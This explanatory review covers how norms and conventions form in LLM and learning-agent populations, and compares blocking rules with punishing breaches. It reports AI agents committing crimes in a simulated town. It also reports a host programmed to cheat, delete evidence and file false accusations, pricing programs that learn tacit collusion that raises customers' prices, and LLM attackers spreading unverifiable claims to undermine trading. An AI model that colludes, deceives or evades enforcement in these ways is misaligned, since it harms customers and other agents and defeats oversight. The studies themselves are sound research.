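In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied how this bias depends on the number of agents. They kept the same payoffs and used pairs of words related to social bias, such as "her" and "his". Running thousands of LLM agents would have been too expensive, so they measured how likely each model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five encounters. They then used these probabilities to simulate large populations.

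Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference the agents already had, sometimes created one where they had none, and sometimes reversed one. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Models that seemed alike individually could also reach opposite results in groups. Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

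Larger populations settled on the favoured word more often, until, at a large enough size, every population that reached agreement chose it. That size ranged from 2 agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

This is because chance matters less in a large group. If agents choose M independently with a probability of 56.3 per cent, as in the third encounter above, Q will still be ahead about one time in five in a group of 24, but less than one time in 10,000 in a group of 1,000. A small group can therefore settle on Q by luck, while in a large group the bias almost always decides the outcome. In some cases, a large population that started with the less favoured word would have kept it, but none settled on that word from a fresh start.

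*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents on pairs of opposing opinions, using newer models such as GPT-5 mini. In larger groups, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own preference for one opinion tended to weaken. Larger groups are therefore at least as likely as small ones to keep an existing majority opinion that their members would not favour individually.

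### Three tests for a norm

Not every shared pattern of behaviour is a norm. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that researchers can apply without knowing how the agents think:

1. **Regularity:** do the agents become more alike in what they do?
2. **Social maintenance:** if agents can no longer affect anything that matters to the others, does the pattern disappear? If it survives, it still counts as long as the same community used to maintain it, as with a norm that people have internalised.
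3. **Multiple equilibria:** if similar groups start again under similar conditions, do some of them settle on a different pattern?

Animals that drink at the same waterhole in a dry landscape fail the second test, because thirst would bring them there even if none of them reacted to the others. High-speed trading, in which firms compete to react to price changes a few milliseconds before their rivals, fails the third test. Each firm's speed affects the others' profits, but every market of this design ends up in the same race. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated cable cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5.

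| Pattern | Regular? | Maintained by the agents? | Could similar groups settle differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals drinking at one waterhole | Yes | No | No |
| Trading firms racing for speed | Yes | Yes | No |
| An LLM copying a scripted majority | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Naming game, below the size threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes, though some names win more often |
| Naming game, above the size threshold | Yes | Yes | No |

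In the copying experiment, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question it could answer correctly on its own. When the prompt also listed several other participants who all gave the same wrong answer, the model often switched to that answer. These participants existed only as text in the prompt, so they could not react to the model or affect anything it might want. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the model was reproducing a habit from human writing rather than following a norm of its own group.

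Such a habit could become a norm if agents started to reward or punish one another for it. In an experiment by Bito and colleagues (2026), also described by Anagnou and Salge, models voted after hearing their peers argue for the other option. Five of the six models conformed more when their votes were public, when the votes counted in a performance review, or when they would have to keep working with the same peers.

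The naming game is a less clear case than the table suggests. Anagnou and Salge infer from its payoffs that the agents maintain the shared name, but the experimenters did not test whether the name would survive without them. In addition, an agent that uses the wrong name loses points because the names don't match, not because its partner disapproves, so the shared name is a convention, like keeping right in an aisle, rather than a norm in the stricter sense.

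The third test is still useful for norms in the stricter sense, because it shows whether a group could have done otherwise. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages where landowners and labourers shared the harvest. Almost everyone in a village split it in the same proportions, but the proportions differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

### Stable rules that help nobody

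If similar groups can settle on different rules, some may settle on bad ones. In the berry game of Vinitsky and colleagues, no agent preferred blue berries, but in some runs many agents happened to plant blue ones early on and punished free riders. The classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved behaviour, the agents then punished anyone who did otherwise, and the garden stayed mostly blue. Red would have been better than blue for half the agents and green would have been better for the other half, and neither would have been worse than blue for anyone.

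Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, used a mathematical model to show that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. This happens when enough members punish both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish, and when being punished is worse than complying and punishing others.

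Suppose ten villagers have to attend a useless ceremony that costs each of them 5 points. Any villager can spend 1 point to take 2 from somebody else. A villager who stays away saves 5 points but loses 18 to the other nine. A villager who attends but refuses to punish an absentee saves 1 point and loses 16 to the other eight. Everyone therefore attends and is ready to punish, so the village wastes 50 points on each ceremony but rarely has to spend anything on punishment.

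The ceremony's value to the village doesn't affect this calculation, because one villager's absence would hardly change that value. The metanorm that stopped cheating in Axelrod's simulation would therefore protect the ceremony just as well.

Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise what the 1992 model implies if non-punishers are not punished. Punishment may spread at first if punishers personally gain more from it than they lose, but second-order free riding keeps it from becoming more than moderately common.

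The model shows that a harmful rule can last once most people enforce it, but it doesn't show that harmful rules are as likely to arise as useful ones. Villages with wasteful ceremonies may shrink, or copy their more successful neighbours. Either process takes time, and neither helps if all the villages have the same harmful rule.

Even agents that never punish can sustain pointless rules. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learning agents together with no established rules, the agents still converged on some. An agent that tentatively followed a possible rule gave the others evidence that the rule existed. The others then began to follow it too, which made the first agent more confident. Many of these rules had no function, but they lasted because the designers had made the agents dislike breaking any rule they believed existed.

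### Pricing programs that punish price cuts

A norm can also benefit those who enforce it and harm everybody else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of simple reinforcement-learning programs set prices for two competing firms. The programs could not communicate and began without any knowledge of the market. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices based on both firms' prices from the previous period. It kept an estimate of the long-run profit for each of the 3,375 combinations of the two previous prices and its own next price.

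After each period, the program updated the estimate for the choice it had just made:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α (alpha) is the weight the program gives new experience, and δ (delta) is the weight it gives the next period relative to this one. In the main experiments, δ was 0.95.

Punishment can keep prices high under this formula. Suppose a firm earns 1 per period while it and its rival keep prices high, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in the long run. If it undercuts its rival, it earns 2 in the current period. If the rival did nothing, the price cut would be worth 2 + 0.95 × 20 = 21, more than the 20 from keeping its price high. But if the rival responds with a price war that reduces the value of the future to 16, the price cut is worth only 2 + 0.95 × 16 = 17.2, so a program that has been through enough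 price wars will keep its price high.

The programs in the experiment learned to do this. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones. Depending on how they learned, they gained between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit that the firms would have made by acting as a single monopoly instead of competing. A product that cost 1 to make would have sold for about 1.47 under competition and more than 1.90 under full collusion, so much of the cost of collusion fell on customers.

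Calvano and colleagues checked that punishment was responsible. Programs without a memory could not detect that a rival had cut its price, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave much less weight to future profits, the figure fell from more than 80 per cent to 16 per cent. About 12 of those 16 points could have come from the limited choice of prices rather than from collusion.

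The pattern also passes Anagnou and Salge's third test. In one set of 1,000 runs with identical settings, the two programs settled on the same constant price in only 28 per cent. In the rest, they charged different prices, moved through a repeating cycle of prices, or both.

These programs typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, which would be impractical for many real firms. The collusion in the Cournot market suggests that LLM agents may not need such long training.

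### How norms change, and who pays

In the village with the useless ceremony, the first person to stay away loses 18 points to save 5. Staying away is worthwhile only if at most two of the other nine villagers still punish absentees, because two people can take only 4 points. The reformers therefore have to persuade seven people to stop punishing absentees, and anyone who stops too early is punished as well. A public announcement that everyone will stop on the same day could spare them that punishment, if they believe it.

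Conventions are easier to change than norms enforced by punishment, because nobody punishes agents who depart from them, but those agents still lose by failing to coordinate. In the naming game, when an agent that insists on a new name meets one that uses the old name, both lose 50 points. The first agent could have gained 100 by using the old name.

A minority that accepts these losses can sometimes convert everyone else. An agent that knew how many others used each name would switch only when more than half of them used the new one, but agents judge from a few recent encounters. Suppose each ordinary agent in a large population uses whichever name most of its last five partners used, while a committed minority always uses the new one.

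| Committed agents | Chance that at least three of an agent's last five partners were committed | Agents using the new name in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 11% |
| 15% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 100% |

Each agent that switches makes the others more likely to encounter the new name. In this example, the new name spreads to the whole population if the committed minority is larger than about 17 per cent, but stops spreading early if the minority is smaller.

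Researchers found a similar tipping point in experiments with people. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes how they let ten groups settle on a name, then added computer programs that kept using a different one. The programs made up 15 to 35 per cent of each group. According to Flint Ashery and colleagues, the results support a threshold of about 25 per cent, although estimates from studies outside the laboratory range from 0.3 to 40 per cent.

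The threshold varied even more among LLM agents. In a group of 48 running on Llama 3, a single committed agent, or 2 per cent, was enough to overturn the less favoured of two names. With Llama 2, as many as 67 per cent of the agents had to be committed. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had shorter memories and the researchers measured the threshold differently. But in every model, the favoured name was harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

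Someone who controls a few agents could also use them to replace a useful convention with a harmful one, and might need very few if the model already favours the harmful one.

The way agents learn also affects how quickly they can drop a rule. For an agent that learns by watching, a single open violation can be strong evidence against a rule, as when the newcomer's confidence in the apple rule fell from 97 to 76 per cent. But if the others punish the violator, the same event confirms the rule. Agents whose classifiers have stopped learning can't revise their view of what the group disapproves of. Freezing the classifiers kept the useful rules in the pollution game from collapsing, but it would also make a bad rule harder to change.

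Customers of the pricing programs have a different problem, because they pay higher prices under the norm but take no part in enforcing it. They can buy less, but they can't protect a price-cutting firm from its rival's response. An outside authority may have to change the conditions that sustain the norm, for instance by limiting what the programs can observe about each other's past prices. Economists have proposed a similar remedy for the trading race that Anagnou and Salge describe. If an exchange collected orders and processed them together at frequent intervals, firms would no longer gain by being a few milliseconds faster.

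## Blocking an act compared with punishing it afterwards

Batch processing at an exchange would be a hard constraint. Fast traders could not get ahead, so nobody would have to catch or fine them. For many rules, designers can choose between blocking an act in this way and punishing it afterwards. The two methods differ in what designers have to know in advance and whom everyone has to trust.

### One tunnel and two ways to protect it

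In *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, Bench-Capon uses the example of two trains that run in opposite directions round a circuit. They have separate tracks except in a narrow tunnel, where they crash if both are inside. To prevent this, the eastbound train may enter only when the westbound train is neither in the tunnel nor waiting to enter.

The railway could fit equipment that locks the eastbound train's brakes until the way is clear, or it could leave the brakes to the driver and impose a fine for each unlawful entry.

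| Task | Locking the brakes | Fining unlawful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | Every condition for entry, in advance and in terms that equipment can detect | The rule and the penalty; a judge can settle unforeseen cases later |
| Observe | The westbound train's position, before every entry | Who entered and when, afterwards and perhaps only in a sample of cases |
| Decide | Lock or release, at once | Whether the entry broke the rule, whether there was an excuse and how large the fine should be |
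| Trust | The equipment and anyone able to alter it | The witnesses or records, the judge, and the driver's response to the threat of a fine |

The equipment has to work at every entry. If it misses a train in the tunnel, the trains can crash, and if it detects a train that isn't there, the eastbound train waits unnecessarily. A large enough fine can still deter offences when inspectors miss some of them, but it can't undo the damage from a crash.

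A fine also requires the driver to know whether entry is lawful, while locked brakes work even if the driver has never heard of the rule. On a long circuit, the eastbound driver may not be able to see where the westbound train is, so a railway that relied on fines would also have to install a signal.

Blocking is easier to check in advance than punishment. Two trains can each be in the tunnel, waiting or away from it, which gives nine combinations, one of them a crash. A block removes some of the possible moves, and a computer can verify that the remaining moves never lead to the crash. Fines leave all the moves possible, so the result depends on how drivers respond, and the designers have to add an agent that imposes the fines. The theorems about social laws assumed that everyone obeys, which a working block ensures.

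### Software that passes on only permitted messages

Blocking is easiest when agents can act only by sending messages. An electronic institution is a software environment, such as an online auction, where agents with different owners deal with one another under fixed rules. The operator can't change the agents' programs but controls the channel between them. Bench-Capon explains that in the simplest version, users choose from a menu with the forbidden actions greyed out.

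Another design gives each agent a governor, a program that receives all the agent's messages before anyone else does. If an agent bids 60 in an auction, its governor might do the following:

1. Check that the agent is a registered buyer and that bidding is open.
2. Check that the agent's account contains at least 60.
3. If so, pass on the bid and reserve the money. If not, discard the bid and return an error message.

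The agent still decides whether to bid and how much, so this is not central command. Governors can hold back an agent's messages, whereas the controllers in the peer-to-peer reputation system observed messages without holding them back.

A governor can guarantee only what happens inside the software. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues point out in *Regulated MAS* that a system can make sure a bank account is never overdrawn, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account contains. It also can't make a seller post the goods. The operator could hold the buyer's money until the parcel arrives, but someone would still have to confirm that it contains the right goods.

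### Where blocking falls short

Software can check the form of a message much more easily than its meaning. A governor can make sure that an advertisement includes a price, but it can't reliably detect a misleading description of the goods.

Locked brakes also stop a train that needs to enter the tunnel in an emergency. Suppose the westbound train breaks down inside, and the only way to rescue its passengers is for the eastbound train to enter slowly. The designers could have added an exception, but only if they had foreseen the breakdown and found a way for the equipment to recognise it. If the railway used fines instead, the driver could enter and explain later.

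Blocks are poorly suited to enforcing obligations. A ticket barrier, for example, can't make passengers pay. To require one of an agent's five possible actions, designers have to block the other four, and the rule then determines the agent's action just as a central planner would.

Finally, a block leaves the agent's aims unchanged, so an agent that wants to harm a rival may look for a method the designers did not block.

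### Acting before the harm or after it

Lawmakers face a similar choice between safety rules, which apply before an accident, and liability, which makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards. Shavell's (1984) economic analysis, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that determine which is better.

| Consideration | Favours safety rules | Favours liability |
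|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The authority understands the danger better than the people involved | The people involved understand it better |
| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed what the injurer owns | The injurer could pay in full |
| Chance of escaping a claim | High | Low |
| Administrative cost | The rule is cheap to apply to everyone | Harm is rare, so there are few cases to deal with |

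Safety rules can work through fines, so a comparison that involves them is not strictly between blocking and punishing. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Shavell distinguished between preventing an act, punishing it whether or not it causes harm, and punishing it only if harm results.

Suppose the owner of the eastbound train gains 50 from entering the tunnel unlawfully, and the entry has a 10 per cent chance of causing a crash that costs others 1,000. These are Shavell's figures for a dangerous act. The expected harm is 100, more than the owner's gain, so the train should wait.

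| Method | What the owner must have for it to work |
|---|---|
| Payment only after a crash | At least 500, since 10% × 500 = 50 |
| A certain fine for every unlawful entry | At least 50 |
| Locked brakes | Nothing |

If offenders often escape liability, courts can make up for this by raising the damages. In *Liability for accidents*, Shavell (2008) sets damages at the harm divided by the probability that the injurer will have to pay, though fewer injurers can afford the higher amount.

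Which method works better depends partly on who knows about the risk. If an authority doesn't know how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, it can wait to see whether harm occurs and then impose a penalty. But if only the authority knows that an insecticide causes cancer, the threat of a penalty won't make users more careful. A ban would work better, unless the authority can tell them about the danger.

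Whether blocking an act costs less than punishing it depends on the setting. A fence round a reservoir is cheaper than guards who catch polluters, but a police officer in every car would be prohibitively expensive. A software governor also supervises each agent individually, but another copy of the program costs almost nothing, so most of the expense is in writing the rule correctly and keeping the software secure.

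Dangerous acts may need to be blocked in advance because a program may own nothing and victims may be unable to trace its owner. But often only the parties know whether an act is harmful, which is a reason to judge it later. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that neither safety rules nor liability is always better, and that using both is generally best. The railway, for example, could lock the brakes and also hold drivers liable for carelessness that the equipment can't detect.

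### Crime in a simulated town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compared blocking with punishment in a simulated town of ten LLM agents. Each agent took a turn every game hour and could use 39 tools for actions such as moving, talking, working and voting. Four of the tools let agents commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers had rebuilt the town from published material about an earlier simulation, Emergence World, in which a population running on a Grok model became violent and died out within four days. They used a Grok model too, because they wanted a hard case.

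To block crimes, the researchers made every action a signed entry in a shared record. A short set of rules, called an action type, determined which entries were valid. The software rejected all four crimes before they took effect.

Study 1 had three runs of three game days for each condition. Runs averaged 12.3 crimes without enforcement and 8.7 when the software signed every action but refused none. This difference means little, because runs without enforcement ranged from 0 to 33 crimes. No crimes occurred with blocking, although one of the three towns still collapsed when agents ran out of energy.

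Other versions allowed a limited number of each crime. In one run, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching. The software also limited punching, but a limit on only the most common crime would not have prevented the switch.

Study 2 added a reward for crime and a penalty for offenders. Punching or intimidating someone gained an agent 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay. Victims and witnesses could report a crime at the police station, and the offender was penalised if the report was upheld. In one condition, the chance of a report being upheld came from Australian crime statistics and was 48.6 per cent for intimidation. In another, the signed record proved every report that matched a real crime. The table gives totals for five runs.

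| Condition | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, proof from the record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There were more crimes overall with punishment than without enforcement. One agent, Anchor, committed most of them, and its profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" through physical confrontations. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when there was punishment, and fewest when proof was certain. But this was a weak test of punishment, because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime and rarely did.

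In Study 3, agents could report crimes from anywhere and reported about a third of them. With uncertain proof, 42 per cent of reports were upheld and there were 154 crimes, compared with 92 per cent and 118 crimes with the signed record. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

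Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculated that crime still paid. An intimidation gained the offender 80 points, and an upheld report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was

- 0.33 × 210 ≈ 69 when proof was certain
- 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34 when proof was uncertain.

Both are less than 80. The penalty would have outweighed the gain only if agents had reported more than 38 per cent of crimes when proof was certain and more than 78 per cent when it was not.

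This makes Anchor's behaviour weaker evidence that sanctions can't deter LLM agents. Anchor committed 233 crimes in Study 3. If all of them had been intimidations, it would have gained 18,640 points and lost 11,340 in sanctions, so an agent that cared only about Influence would also have kept committing crimes. But Anchor probably wasn't making this calculation. In its written reasoning, it treated reports as more conflict, and in Study 2 crime did not clearly fall when the researchers removed the effects of Influence. A larger penalty might therefore not have stopped Anchor, but this would need to be tested.

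The signed record also may not fully explain the lower number of crimes in Study 3. Agents in the signed-record condition read that a reported crime was always proven, and reading this may have deterred them as much as the proof itself.

The absence of crime under blocking shows that the software worked, but it shows little about the agents, because they could not have committed a crime. They could still insult or mislead one another in permitted messages. The researchers measured neither this nor how much blocking hinders useful work. They cite results for CaMeL, a security system that restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data. Agents completed 77 per cent of a set of tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without any defence.

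### Blocking without a trusted host

In the first three studies, one honest program ran the town and checked every action. In Study 4, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations, A, B and C, with Anchor in C. In some runs, C hosted the town, and its software blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged all reports. In other runs, each organisation had its own copy of the record and checked every action itself.

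The researchers also programmed C to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, tried to delete the evidence, and every four hours had one of its agents accuse an innocent agent of another organisation. Each condition had five runs of two game days.

| Who checked the actions | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| C as an honest host | 0 | – |
| C as a cheating host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| All three organisations, none cheating | 0 | – |
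| All three organisations, C cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host also rejected all 42 genuine complaints about its agents' crimes. With the shared record, an organisation's approval of its own agents' actions did not count. If Anchor tried to punch one of A's agents, C's software approved the action, but A's and B's software rejected it, so it never took effect. When C falsely accused one of A's agents, B's software found no such crime in the record, so the report failed.

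A hard constraint therefore doesn't need a central authority. No organisation could commit the listed crimes, but no single organisation controlled the checks that prevented them, and each agent still chose its own actions. An honest central host prevented crime just as well as the shared record did, but with the shared record the parties don't have to know whether a host is honest.

The agents did little to protect themselves from the cheating host. Those in A and B filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, but none succeeded. No agent proposed expelling anyone from C.

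The shared record was designed to defeat these cheats, so the result demonstrates the design but does not test it against a determined attacker. The researchers did not test two organisations cheating together, and C never refused to approve the lawful actions of A and B. C could presumably have brought the town to a standstill by refusing, since each action needed the approval of every other organisation. A single program still carried out the approved actions, and the agents had no means of attacking the software.

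The studies also used only one model, one main offender instructed to seek conflict, and three to five short runs per condition. Two authors designed the protocol for the shared record, and all three designed the system of action types. To limit bias from this stake in the results, they registered their hypotheses in advance and published the data from every run.

### Mediators, courts and sanctions in a market

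Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested a form of blocking that agents could choose for each trade. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods, so making two units and swapping both gained it 6 − 2 = 4 points. But an agent that received an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing.

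The researchers compared eight arrangements over 200 rounds. From round 51 they gradually added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders. The main arrangements worked as follows:

- **Mediator:** if both sides handed a trade to a neutral program, it exchanged the goods and neither side could cheat.
- **Contracts:** two agents could sign a contract under which a side that failed to deliver paid the other 6 points.
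- **Court:** a victim could pay 1 point to file a complaint. If it succeeded, the cheat lost 5 points and the victim received 3. If it failed, the victim paid another 2.
- **Costly sanctions:** any agent could spend 1 point to take 3 from another.

The table shows the average points earned by an honest agent.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, before the cheats arrived | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
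| Mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. The mediator did best, and honest agents earned more with it in each successive quarter of the experiment, even as the number of cheats grew. But automatic penalties did slightly better than messages alone, so some punishment helped. The two arrangements in which agents had to pay to punish a cheat or to complain about one did worst.

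Second-order free riding, to which Ng and Shen attribute the failure of costly sanctions, can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished anyone, the agents should have earned about as much as they did with messages alone, but they earned far less even before the cheats arrived. They may have wasted points by punishing one another, as LLM agents did in some public goods games.

Compared with not complaining, going to court left a victim 2 points better off if it won and 3 points worse off if it lost, so a complaint was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above 60 per cent. The court checked complaints against a public ledger, which should have made honest ones fairly safe, but agents rarely used the court.

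The researchers ran each arrangement once, with one model, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. They also supplied the mediator, which was a neutral program. If one of the traders had run it, the others would have faced the same risk as the organisations with a cheating host.

The researchers then replaced the simple cheats with LLM agents and tried six sets of instructions for undermining the market. The most effective attack reduced honest agents' earnings from 1,556 to 1,350 points. Part of it used messages the mediator could not block. A cheat would mention a real trade, then claim that the trading partner was saving its best terms for somebody else. Agents could verify the trade but not the claim. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367.

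### Contracts, mediators and repeated dealings

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of supporting cooperation in four simpler games, using six LLM agents, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma that the two rival robots faced in the aisle, with the same payoffs. Each robot gets 2 if both keep clear and 1 if both block. If only one blocks, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

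A mediator can solve this problem. If both robots hand over control, it keeps both clear, and if only one does, it blocks on that robot's behalf. If B has handed over control, A gets 2 by doing the same and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B hasn't, A loses nothing by using the mediator, because blocking is A's best move anyway.

A contract can solve this problem by requiring any robot that blocks to pay the other robot 2. If the other robot keeps clear, blocking then yields 3 − 2 = 1, compared with 2 for keeping clear. If the other robot blocks, keeping clear yields 0 + 2 = 2, compared with 1 for blocking. In the experiment, the agents proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on them.

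Agents can also cooperate without either if they expect to meet again. In the repeated games, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Two robots that always keep clear can therefore expect 10 points each. If one blocks in the first round and both block from then on, the one that blocked first can expect 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 points. In the reputation games, agents changed partners every round but could see a partner's recent record.

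The table shows the average payoff across the four games, on a scale where 0 per cent means nobody cooperated and 100 per cent means everyone did. The last column shows the result of a calculation in which models that scored well became more common and the others became less common.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of a partner's past partners | 23% | – |
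| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts came first in Tewolde and colleagues' study but did worse than messages alone in Ng and Shen's market. Traders in the market completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only exchange messages. The likely reason is the effort of negotiating a new contract for each trade, whereas Tewolde and colleagues' agents voted on one contract for the whole game.

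In the repeated games, no software prevented an agent from exploiting its partner, and the only penalty was that the partner could stop cooperating. Once successful models had spread, this penalty worked almost as well as a mediator or a contract, which qualifies the case for blocking.

Reputation was much less effective, although Tewolde and colleagues proved that it can in theory sustain cooperation, as the other arrangements can. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They also did worse when they had more information about a partner's past.
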